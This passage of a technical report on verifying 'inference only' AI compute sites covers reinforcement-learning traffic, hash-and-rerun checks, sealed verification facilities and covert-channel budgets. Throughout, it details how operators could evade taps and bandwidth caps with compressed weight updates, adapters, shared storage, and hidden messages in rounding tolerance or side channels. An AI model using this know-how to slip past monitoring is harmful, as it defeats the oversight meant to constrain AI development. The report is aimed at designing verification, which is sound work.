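The trainer makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If every rollout in a group succeeds or every one fails, the group provides no training signal, so the generators have to produce more rollouts.

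*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes one such run, in which Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights using generators scattered around the world. In each round, the generators made 16 attempts at each of 256 tasks, and the trainer used the 4,096 rollouts for eight updates. Generation took 4 to 4.5 times as many operations as training, or about 80 percent of the total.

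Other estimates of generation's share vary. *SortedRL* (2026) gives up to 70 percent of computing resources when answers can reach 16,000 tokens. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives more than 70 percent of the time for agents that use tools. In a test described in *OrchestrRL* (2026), 40 of 72 chips (56 percent) generated rollouts, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that generation and training usually take about equally long. The share can also change during a run. In one run described in *Libra* (2026), the average rollout grew from about 2,500 to 11,500 tokens, so generation gradually overtook training.

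Federico Cassano, who led research on the Composer 2 coding model at the company Cursor, thinks the high figures reflect inefficient software. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, he argues that training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. Fully efficient generators would therefore need only a third as many chips as the trainer, or a quarter of the total. But this assumes the trainer uses every rollout and the generators use their chips as efficiently as the trainer does. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning achieves 5 to 20 percent of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15 to 35 percent for pretraining. In practice, more than half of the machines may well be generating text, just as they would for customers.

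### Traffic between generators and trainer

Rollouts reach the trainer mostly as text, which takes up little space. If those in INTELLECT-2 averaged 10,000 tokens, a round would come to

4,096 × 10,000 × 4 bytes ≈ 160 MB

or 0.12 MB/s over a round of 22 minutes, for all the generators together.

Mixture-of-experts models can require more data per token. Small rounding differences may lead the trainer to use different experts from those that generated a token, which disrupts learning. Cursor's generators therefore also send the trainer a record of which experts they used. If a model uses 8 experts in each of 60 layers, and each choice takes two bytes, this adds 960 bytes per token. That is almost four times the size of a message carrying a single token to a customer, so these rollouts could noticeably raise a pod's outgoing traffic unless the operator compressed them.

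Inside the trainer, copies of the model exchange gradients much as in pretraining, but less often. INTELLECT-2's trainer made one update about every 165 seconds, compared with every 19.9 seconds in DeepSeek's pretraining. Cassano says Cursor could spread its generators around the world but had to keep the trainer in one cluster. Taps on that cluster's scale-out network could record the all-reduce. Low-communication training may eventually remove this clue too. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) combined DiLoCo with compression for reinforcement learning. With four trainers and a 7-billion-weight model, they cut traffic between trainers more than 100-fold compared with ordinary data parallelism, and the model learned about as well as with plain DiLoCo.

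For a model with a trillion weights, the trainer might also fit into a single Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, so taps on the scale-out network would capture only rollouts and new weights. At 20 percent of its peak speed, the rack would perform about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. If other racks did four times as much work generating rollouts, the whole run would reach 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, as many as training Llama 3.1 405B took.

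The weights are therefore the most useful traffic for a verifier to look for. If a pod receives 1 TB of weights every 10 minutes, its incoming traffic averages

1 TB / 600 s ≈ 1.7 GB/s

This rate is over 900 times the 1.8 MB/s of prompts that a unit of 256 chips normally receives, and 17 times the 96 MB/s of answers it sends. The transfer runs mainly one way, like other model loading, whereas an all-reduce runs both ways. KV cache transfers can look similar in volume and direction, but each cache normally goes to one machine, while every generator gets the same weights. Identical traffic hashes at many pods would reveal such a broadcast, unless the operator encrypted each connection with a different key.

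### Compressed updates and adapters

Operators can make the broadcast much smaller without losing any information, because most of the weights that generators use don't change from one update to the next. Trainers usually keep a precise copy of each weight, while generators use a 16-bit version with only about two to three significant digits. A weight of 0.01 changes in the 16-bit version only after it has moved by roughly 0.00004. A typical update in reinforcement learning is around 0.000003, so most updates have no effect on the 16-bit version until enough of them have accumulated. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 percent of the 16-bit weights stay the same from one update to the next. Jiang and colleagues found that only 0.6 to 1.2 percent changed in six other models.

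The trainer can therefore send only the values that changed, along with their positions. In a real run over the internet, Miahi and Belilovsky cut an update for a 7-billion-weight model from 14 GB to 108 MB, a factor of 130, and the generators still got exactly the right weights.

The trainer can also leave the original weights alone and train a small adapter. In the usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the model uses

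W_new = W + B × A

where W is one of the original tables of weights, and B and A are two much narrower tables. If W measures 7,000 by 7,000, it holds 49 million numbers. With a width of 16, B and A together hold only 224,000, or about 0.5 percent as many. The trainer's gradients shrink by the same proportion, since only B and A change.

The computing shrinks far less. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) estimates the arithmetic for an update, as a share of what a full one takes, by

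0.85 + 0.15 × (share of weights trained)

which is still about 85 percent when the adapter has 0.5 percent of the weights. A run could therefore exceed a limit on operations while producing very little traffic.

The table applies these methods to a 1 TB model with an update every 10 minutes. The last column uses Lucid Computing's proposed cap of 125 MB/s per rack.

| Update | Size | Average incoming traffic | Compared with prompts for 256 chips | Time to send under the cap |
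|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 1 TB | 1,700 MB/s | 930 times | 2.2 hours |
| Changes only, 20 times smaller | 50 GB | 83 MB/s | 46 times | 7 minutes |
| Changes only, 130 times smaller | 7.7 GB | 13 MB/s | 7 times | 1 minute |
| LoRA adapter, 0.5% of the weights | 5 GB | 8 MB/s | 5 times | 40 seconds |

A cap meant to stop pretraining would therefore delay only the first kind of update. Tighter caps would work better. Sending the adapter would take 1.4 hours at Sarbakysh and Moskvin's limit of 1 MB/s, and 11 hours under Scher and Thiergart's cap.

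The operator can also send updates less often. Sending the adapter once an hour would average 1.4 MB/s, less than the prompts need. The generators would then work with older weights, and too long a delay would make training worse. In a test with a small model, Jaghouar and colleagues found no harm from a delay of up to four rounds.

Honest operators have little reason to compress weight updates inside a data center, because transfers there are fast. *What Broke & Why* measured 0.019 seconds to send 27 GB of weights over NVLink, less than 0.2 percent of a training step. A verifier who calibrated an alarm on such systems would therefore expect much larger updates than an evasive operator would send.

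### Generators far from the trainer

In INTELLECT-2, relay servers sent 62 GB of weights to the generators in each round. The transfer took an average of 14 minutes at about 590 Mb/s, during which the generators kept working with weights from at least two rounds earlier. Averaged over a 22-minute round, each location received about 376 Mb/s. The finished model scored 78.8 on a mathematics competition test, compared with 76.6 for its starting model, but lost about two points on a test of following instructions. The run is better evidence that dispersed generation works than that it produces large improvements.

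Cursor used the same approach to train Composer 2, a much stronger model with a trillion weights. According to the Sequoia Capital interview, each training step took 5 to 15 minutes and produced a new 1 TB version of the model. Cursor's partner Fireworks AI sent only the changes, which were about 20 times smaller than the full model, to four widely separated clusters, usually in less than a minute. Fireworks AI's *Frontier RL Is Cheaper Than You Think* reports an average change of 20.3 GiB for a 1,024 GiB model, or 2 percent. Because full copies were also sent occasionally, the total reduction in data sent over 50 steps was 94 percent, close to the factor of 20. Fireworks sells this service, but independent work supports its main finding. *RL over Commodity Networks* (2026) describes a system spread across up to four regions that came within 9 percent of the speed of a single data center,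 with models of up to 14 billion weights.

The setup would complicate monitoring. Each cluster fetched its updates from shared online storage and had no direct connection to the trainer, so flow records at a generator would show only a storage service. When demand was low, Cursor also borrowed chips that were serving an older model to customers, so the same machines could serve users by day and help train a new model at night. Training requests may also look like customer requests, since the generators in *INTELLECT-3* (2025), Prime Intellect's next system, are standard inference servers with the usual customer interface.

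### Synthetic data and distillation

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training a later model. Generating it is physically the same as any other inference, because the chips run the same forward passes and don't need to receive new weights. It is part of training only because of where the output goes and how it is eventually used.

An inference site can produce a great deal of such data. Cankaya's example site with 200,000 chips generates about 300 million tokens a second, so it would produce 15 trillion tokens, the size of a pretraining dataset, in 14 hours. Storing them at 4 bytes each would add 1.2 GB/s to the storage network, about 0.001 percent of the traffic Cankaya expects there, so a storage tap that measured only volume would not detect the increase.

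The verifier could instead compare how much output leaves the pods with how much leaves the building. A large gap would suggest that the operator was keeping output that no user received. But some services hide a model's intermediate reasoning from users, which would produce the same gap. And if the operator sent the data to an outside company, the traffic would look like answers going to any other customer.

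Synthetic data can also consist of tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, reports that the company created 25 times as many synthetic tasks for that model as for Composer 2. In one type of task, an AI agent removes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to rebuild it. The program's existing tests determine the score. The chips do the same work to prepare such a task as they do to help a customer edit code.

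In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The simplest version trains the student on the teacher's answers. A richer version also uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token. The student then learns to reduce

Σ p(v) × log(p(v) / q(v))

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two models agree completely.

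These probabilities take up much more space than the answers. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, each generated token comes with 256 KB of data. A unit of 256 chips that generates 385,000 tokens a second would send out 99 GB/s, about 1,000 times its normal traffic. But the operator could send only the 100 most likely tokens and their probabilities, which takes about 500 bytes per generated token. The unit would then send 193 MB/s, only twice the normal rate for packaged answers. If the teacher and student are in the same pod, no data has to cross the tap. This arrangement would suit a form of distillation that Cursor used, in which the teacher is the same model as the student but with a hint added to its prompt.

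### Defining "inference only"

An "inference only" declaration could mean that no chip at the site computes gradients. A site that generated rollouts all day for a trainer elsewhere would comply. Its operator might not consider this evasive, since companies already sell rollout generation as a service. Baseten's *Optimizing delta weight syncs for managed rollouts* describes one such service, in which customers run the trainer and Baseten runs the generators, with weight updates arriving in less than 40 seconds.

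A stricter definition would cover what happens to the outputs and how often the weights may change.

| Activity | What the declaration would have to state | What a tap could check |
|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | Whether outputs may go to a scorer or trainer, at any site | Very little from volume, because the work resembles customer service |
| Full weight updates | Which versions the site may load, and how often | Large, regular incoming transfers |
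| Compressed updates and adapters | That they count as new versions | Volume where incoming traffic is low; otherwise only the contents |
| Stored outputs | What the operator may keep, for how long and for whom | Where the data goes, but not its later use |
| Output probabilities | How many may leave the pod with each token | Full lists from volume, short lists only from the contents |

Limiting weight updates is probably the easiest of these rules to enforce, and it would interfere with reinforcement learning even if the verifier never recognized a rollout. INTELLECT-2's trainer typically rejected rollouts from outdated weights. If a site could load new weights only once a month, its rollouts would soon be too outdated for the usual training method. The operator could still collect a month's output from the fixed model and train on the best of it, but each cycle of improvement would take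 much longer.

Such a rule would also affect ordinary products. Cursor uses customers' reactions as scores and releases an improved version of Composer several times a day. Each customer session is therefore also a rollout, so no definition could ban all rollouts and still allow all serving of customers. The parties would have to decide whether an operator may train on its users' feedback. They could allow it at declared training sites and require inference-only sites to discard the feedback, although a tap could not confirm that the operator had discarded it.

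Rules based on a computing threshold need a similar decision. If the parties counted only the trainer's operations in a run like INTELLECT-2, they would leave out about four fifths of the computing. To count rollout generation as well, the verifier would need to know which of a site's inference was for training, and could not tell this from traffic volumes. Checking outputs against a declared model would not help either, because a rollout is a genuine output of that model.

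### How much pretraining detection still covers

Pretraining no longer accounts for most of the computing behind some strong models. Cursor says that 85 percent of the computing for Composer 2.5 went into additional training and reinforcement learning on top of Kimi K2.5, an open model from Moonshot AI. The figure includes further pretraining on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower. Digital Applied, a marketing agency, reports that the earlier Composer 1.5 also used more computing after pretraining than was used to pretrain its base model.

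Developers can make large gains this way without a new base model. Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 both started from Kimi K2.5, but Composer 2.5 scored 69.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, compared with 61.7 percent for Composer 2. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. The data company Scale AI says its work for AI developers is now mostly reinforcement learning (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). If an agreement stopped all new pretraining, anyone who already had a good base model, including an open one, could still use these methods.

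The frontier companies have not published what share of their training is now reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* says there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales. It also notes that reinforcement learning can let a model do tasks it could not do before, however long it was allowed to think. This suggests that reinforcement learning does more than draw out abilities created in pretraining.

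Still, the same developers continue to invest in pretraining. According to Cassano, Composer 2's further pretraining on code was almost as large as a full pretraining run, and it would have produced the usual gradient traffic. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that larger improvements than INTELLECT-2's would probably require a better base model or better data and tasks. Detecting pretraining would therefore still limit how much developers could improve their models, but less so in the first years of an agreement, while they were still improving their existing base models.

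## Checking recorded traffic against declared work

Traffic volume cannot distinguish an approved model from a forbidden one of the same size, but hashes of the traffic can if a sealed facility later reruns a random sample of the declared work. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* follows a single user request through this process.

### From a request to a verdict

The request reaches the chips through a tapped link, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap divides the traffic into groups of packets, without identifying the request or the answer, and computes one hash per group, leaving out the headers. In Amodo's tests, skipping the headers hardly affected the hashing speed. In Cankaya's research note, the tap adds a timestamp to each hash. In the newer system overview, both parties instead note when each hash arrives, because a malicious tap could hide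 a message in the last digits of its timestamps.

The operator keeps the hashed data and a manifest, which lists what each hash covers. In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, each hash covers 150 packets with one token each. If one answer has 120 tokens and the next has 70, the first hash covers the whole first answer and 30 tokens of the second. The operator must know this split to reproduce the hash later.

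Hashing packets in groups also protects users' privacy. If each hash covered a single token, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary and look up every token of an answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialized chip, computing 200 trillion hashes a second for a month, could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text. They recommend at least 10 tokens per message, or one hash for every 100 packets.

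Storing the data is affordable. At a site with 100,000 chips that sends 200 million tokens a second, each in a 200-byte message, a year of answers takes up 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million TB). The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1 percent of the site's cost. Storing only the tokens, at 4 bytes each, would take about 25 petabytes, but the operator would then have to be able to rebuild the messages exactly.

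Weeks or months later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the check proceeds as follows:

1. The operator gives the facility the data behind those hashes, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the work.
2. The facility's machines hash the data and compare the results with the verifier's hashes.
3. They reassemble the prompts and answers, and rerun the declared model on the prompts.
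4. If the outputs match, they check whether the work obeyed the rules, for instance whether the model was on the approved list.
5. The machines compare their verdicts, and only a pass or fail leaves the facility. After a fail, they might also identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

An operator who cannot produce data that matches a hash fails the check outright. If the rerun gives a different output, the parties have to investigate, because the operator may have lied about the work or there may have been a technical fault. If the machines produce conflicting results, no verdict leaves the facility and the parties investigate the machines.

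The verifier can also check old records again with better software. A cheat would therefore have to fool programs that nobody has written yet.

### An undeclared model with normal traffic

Suppose an operator serves users with a secretly trained model but declares an approved model of the same size. Both models produce the same number of tokens at the same speed, so a classifier or a bandwidth cap would not reveal the difference. But the hashes commit the operator to the secret model's answers. When the facility runs the approved model on the same prompts, it gets different answers, and the operator cannot replace the original answers because new ones wouldn't match the hashes.

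Even a close copy of a model would usually fail this check. If two models chose the same token 99 percent of the time, they would produce identical 500-token answers in only 0.7 percent of cases. To catch smaller differences, the agreement could require the operator to send a hash of some of the model's internal numbers with each answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) suggests using the numbers from the last layer at the last token, because they depend on the whole computation before them.

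This would also help enforce a limit on weight updates. After any update, however small, the model's rollouts would not match a rerun with the old weights. Rollouts from an unchanged, declared model would still pass.

### A gateway that each side can check

For these checks to work, the tap must record all important traffic without leaking the operator's secrets. The gateway that Cankaya and colleagues designed for external links meets both requirements without needing a chip that both sides trust. Each side supplies some of the devices, and the other side monitors their output through passive splitters.

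Outgoing packets first pass through an active warden, an active tap that cleans up header fields. Some of these fields have to be random for security, so the warden can't simply set them to zero. But if either party chose the random values, it could use them to send messages. The parties therefore flip a coin electronically. One party's device picks a number a and the other's picks b, and each commits to its number before either reveals it. The warden then uses

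r = a XOR b

where XOR gives a 1 for every bit in which the two numbers differ and a 0 for the rest. If at least one party chose at random, r is random, and neither party can steer it. The devices prepare these numbers in advance so that packets don't have to wait. The warden also releases packets on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries little information.

The verifier's processor then hashes the contents.

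| Device | Supplied by | What could go wrong | How the other side checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random number generators | Each side supplies one | One side tries to steer the result | Both must commit before either reveals its number |
| Hash processor | Verifier | It sends secrets along with the hashes | The operator recomputes every hash |
| Device that resends the hashes at fixed times | Operator | It changes or drops hashes | The verifier's processor gets a copy of its output |

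The gateway still needs testing in hardware. The researchers' software simulation handled about 39 Mb/s, while a typical external link carries 100 Gb/s. Other researchers have built wardens that work at 100 Gb/s, but each serves a single owner who trusts the device. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

### Inside the sealed facility

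Rerunning a model takes far more complex hardware than computing hashes, and complex hardware is harder to trust. The system overview therefore calls for at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They use different hardware and software, so a single flaw is unlikely to affect them all. Every cluster receives the same data, and nothing leaves until their results agree.

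Within each cluster, a small, simple computer can direct fast, untrusted AI chips. It gives the chips the prompt and compares their output with the answer that the operator recorded. The chips don't receive that answer, so a compromised chip can't fake a match.

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem because they may need to confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. Systems such as CIVET and TRIS analyze radiation measurements and show inspectors only a yes or no. But according to the system overview, three decades of such work have produced no electronics that rival states both trust, except extremely simple chips. This record is a strong argument for separate machines that check one another.

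The most serious objection to the facility is that the verifier's machines handle the operator's model weights and users' conversations. The system overview proposes putting the facility inside the operator's data center, behind one-way links, so that confidential data never leaves the site. The operator sees every verdict before the verifier uses it. A malicious machine could still leak data one bit at a time by deliberately disagreeing with the others, so the parties would need to agree on how many such disagreements to tolerate.

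Even a few leaked bits could matter here, so the facility needs stricter security than the data center as a whole. But it might fill only three racks, which are much easier to guard. The parties also have to decide how many facilities to build. Building one at every data center keeps the data on site but creates more places that could leak, while sharing one requires moving encrypted data between sites.

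Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually replace the facility. Such a proof shows that a computation was correct without revealing its confidential inputs. The system overview cites a test in which one A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove a single pass over 2,048 tokens by a model with 13 billion weights. A hundred such chips could produce nearly 11,000 proofs a day, enough for useful random checks. But the proofs work with whole numbers and do not yet reproduce the rounding in AI chips, so the overview treats them as a second choice for now.

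### How many records to check

If a share f of the records is false, and the verifier checks n random ones, the chance of finding at least one false record is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

For a 95 percent chance, the verifier needs about 3/f checks.

| Records checked | If 1% are false | If 0.1% are false | If 0.01% are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% | 3% |
| 1,000 | Practically 100% | 63% | 10% |
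| 3,000 | Practically 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Practically 100% | Practically 100% | 63% |

The total number of records doesn't appear in the formula, so a very large site needs no more checks than a small one. Repeating the checks daily also helps. At 3,000 a day, the verifier would have a 95 percent chance of catching even a 0.01 percent share within ten days.

Sampling is much less likely to catch rare violations. The system overview assumes that a fleet of 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day, so 0.1 percent of them would be 17 million. If only one request were false, 3,000 checks would have about a one in six million chance of finding it.

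The extra machines for this are modest. Cankaya considers 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, for a model that uses 100 billion weights per token. A rerun takes about two operations per weight and token:

2 × 100 billion × 3,200 × 6,000 ≈ 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations

About three server processors could do the reruns in a day with ordinary arithmetic. Imitating the rounding of AI chips takes at least ten times as much computation. The verifier would then need 30 or more processors and more efficient imitation software than exists today. The facility's security and the taps would probably cost more than the processors. An agreement could start with a simple bandwidth cap and add reruns later, as Lucid Computing plans to do.

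### Why a rerun may not match

Computers store most numbers in AI models with limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. With three significant digits, for example,

(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

A model adds up billions of numbers for every token, and because of rounding, the order of addition can change the result. That order depends on the chip model, the software version, how many chips share the work and how many requests the system processes in a batch. Most differences are tiny, but if two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model chooses. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the rest of the answer may then differ too.

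Cankaya tested how often this happens when the conditions stay the same. With standard inference software and prompts of typically 10,000 tokens, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit, even on different units of the same chip. The exceptions were some AI models with weights stored as small integers. Their software let chips add numbers in whatever order they became available, which varies from run to run.

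Some major software updates changed the model's internal numbers by 1 to 5 percent. The batch size often affected them too, but the content of the other requests in the batch never did. The operator therefore has to record the chip model, the exact weights, the division of work, the software versions and the batch size. Of these, only the batch size changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one number per pass through the model. Services that mix prompts and answers in one batch must also record text lengths.

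The verifier doesn't need the same type of chip to rerun the work. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia chips. In one test with a 4,000-token text, all 71 million internal numbers it calculated for a small model matched the real chip's. The program doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, although several of them gave identical results in the repeated runs.

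Operators can also change their software to make reruns easier. Cankaya cites one method that gives the same results at any batch size but reduces throughput by about 20 percent, while DeepSeek reports minimal overhead for its V4 model. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a system that generates tokens at full speed, then replays them in blocks of fixed size so that the additions always happen in the same order. The system releases tokens to users only after this check. Another approach is to calculate with whole numbers, which add up to the same total in any order. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) uses this method to produce outputs with the same hash every time, but the converted model only approximates the original in some operations.

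Evidence for training is weaker. Cankaya tested only inference, and notes that some training software adds gradients in an unpredictable order, although more predictable alternatives exist. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), recomputed training steps gave nearly the same weights as the originals, but the errors grew as more steps were recomputed in a row. For inference, using 32-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones reduced errors by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 in the same study. Checking declared training would therefore probably require some tolerance for error, at least at first. It would also require taps on the internal links or a boundary around the whole training cluster.

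### A budget for hidden messages

Tolerance for error lets the operator hide messages. If the check accepts any of several tokens where rounding could have changed the choice, the operator can encode information in which one it picks. Preventing this entirely is unrealistic, so researchers ask how much data could get out unnoticed and whether it would be enough to be useful.

Cankaya considers a 100,000-chip cluster that generates 100 million tokens a second. An operator smuggling out 0.1 percent of the cluster's output would have to send 100,000 tokens a second, which takes 1.6 to 3.2 Mb/s at 16 to 32 bits per token. Smuggling out 0.01 percent would take a tenth of that bandwidth.

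By this standard, approximate checks are too loose. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Rinberg and colleagues in which the best approximate check still left room for about 0.1 bits per token. In Cankaya's cluster, that adds up to 10 Mb/s, at least three times what the operator would need. For a cluster with twice as many chips, each twice as fast, the figure is 40 Mb/s, enough to send out a 1 TB model in less than three days. These are worst cases because they assume the operator controls every answer. Exact reruns could bring this capacity close to zero if the operator also can't freely choose the random numbers that models use to pick tokens.

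Other ways to hide data in the traffic have less capacity. An operator could fake hardware failures and encode a message in where answers break off, but at normal failure rates this would carry only about one kilobit a day at a site with 200,000 chips. Diagnostic data, such as chip temperatures, is harder to check because rerunning the work can't reproduce it. The agreement could limit it to rounded averages, sent in a fixed format at fixed times. Cankaya roughly estimates that about 100 bits per second could still leak through the external taps under such rules, but has no measurements of real traffic to support this figure.

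Information could also leave by physical routes other than the tapped fibers. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) surveys these routes and suggests tolerating a few kilobits per second. At 5 kb/s, a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would take more than three years to leave. The defenses rely on a basic law of communication:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

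C is the most data a channel can carry per second, B is the range of frequencies it uses, and S/N is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. Enclosures and filters weaken any hidden signal, and devices under the verifier's control add noise. Sensors and unannounced inspections make it risky to use a stronger signal. MIRI estimates that the materials for a unit of eight racks would cost $35,000 to $150,000, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of the racks' price. Guards and inspections would cost extra. The estimates come from three weeks of research, and the design still needs a prototype and a serious attempt to defeat it.

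| For a cluster of 100,000 chips | Data rate |
|---|---|
| Needed to smuggle out 0.1% of the output | 1.6–3.2 Mb/s |
| Needed to smuggle out 0.01% of the output | 0.16–0.32 Mb/s |
| Available in answers if checks tolerate rounding | 10 Mb/s |
| Available through the taps under strict rules | 0.0001 Mb/s |
| Available around the taps, at 5 kb/s for each unit of 576 chips | 0.9 Mb/s |

The last row shows that a small tolerance per unit can add up. If every unit could leak 5 kb/s out of the building, the total would be enough to smuggle out more than 0.01 percent of the cluster's output. The parties would therefore need a leakage limit for the whole site as well as for each unit.

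A tight budget stops an operator from secretly making large-scale use of a cluster, but not from learning a short result. At 100 bits per second, a 256-bit encryption key would take less than three seconds to send out. The operator can also send instructions in freely, because users' prompts can contain anything.

### Work that never crosses the tap

An operator could also use the chips for secret work and keep the results inside the data center. Checks of recorded traffic would not catch this, because every record that left the site would be genuine. The verifier also needs the kind of chip-hour bookkeeping that Scher and Thiergart describe.

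A unit of 256 chips has 6,144 chip-hours a day. If the declared requests should take 5,200 of them, the remaining 944 are unexplained. Over a year, at 40 percent of an H100's peak speed, those unexplained hours would allow about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the limit in the strictest treaty proposal. A site with 781 such units could perform nearly 4 × 10²⁶ operations in its unexplained time, although using that time for a single training run would normally produce traffic between the units.

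Some of this idle time will be innocent, since demand for AI services rises and falls. Power or current measurements like those Kimpson used could show whether supposedly idle chips were busy. An operator might also claim that the declared work took longer than it did. Rerunning the work can help expose this because it confirms which software and batch size the operator used, and so roughly how long the work should have taken.

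They can even reveal hidden requests within a batch, since the batch size affects the rounding. But Cankaya found that some neighboring batch sizes gave identical results, and that batch size made no difference when the model processed prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens. Software that makes reruns easier by giving the same result at every batch size would remove this clue, so an agreement might require software whose rounding depends on batch size. The system overview mentions work on accounting for chip time, but there are no public results yet.

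The verifier can also check memory, since a secret model has to be stored somewhere. It fills all the memory that the operator claims is free with random data, then asks for random pieces of that data. If a hidden model occupied some of the space, the machine could not hold all the data. The machine might fetch the missing pieces from another server, but that would take about 1 to 2 microseconds, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for local memory. A timer close to the machine could in principle detect the difference.

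The verifier can also use this method to wipe a machine completely. Filling a whole pod's working memory would take tens of minutes, and filling its drives would take hours. Afterwards, the operator would have to reload every model through the taps, and a hidden training run would lose its progress unless the operator had saved it elsewhere. Frequent wipes would disrupt honest services, so the parties would have to agree on a schedule. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes Amodo's first wiping experiments as early work. Its author knows of no demonstration that a timer on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.
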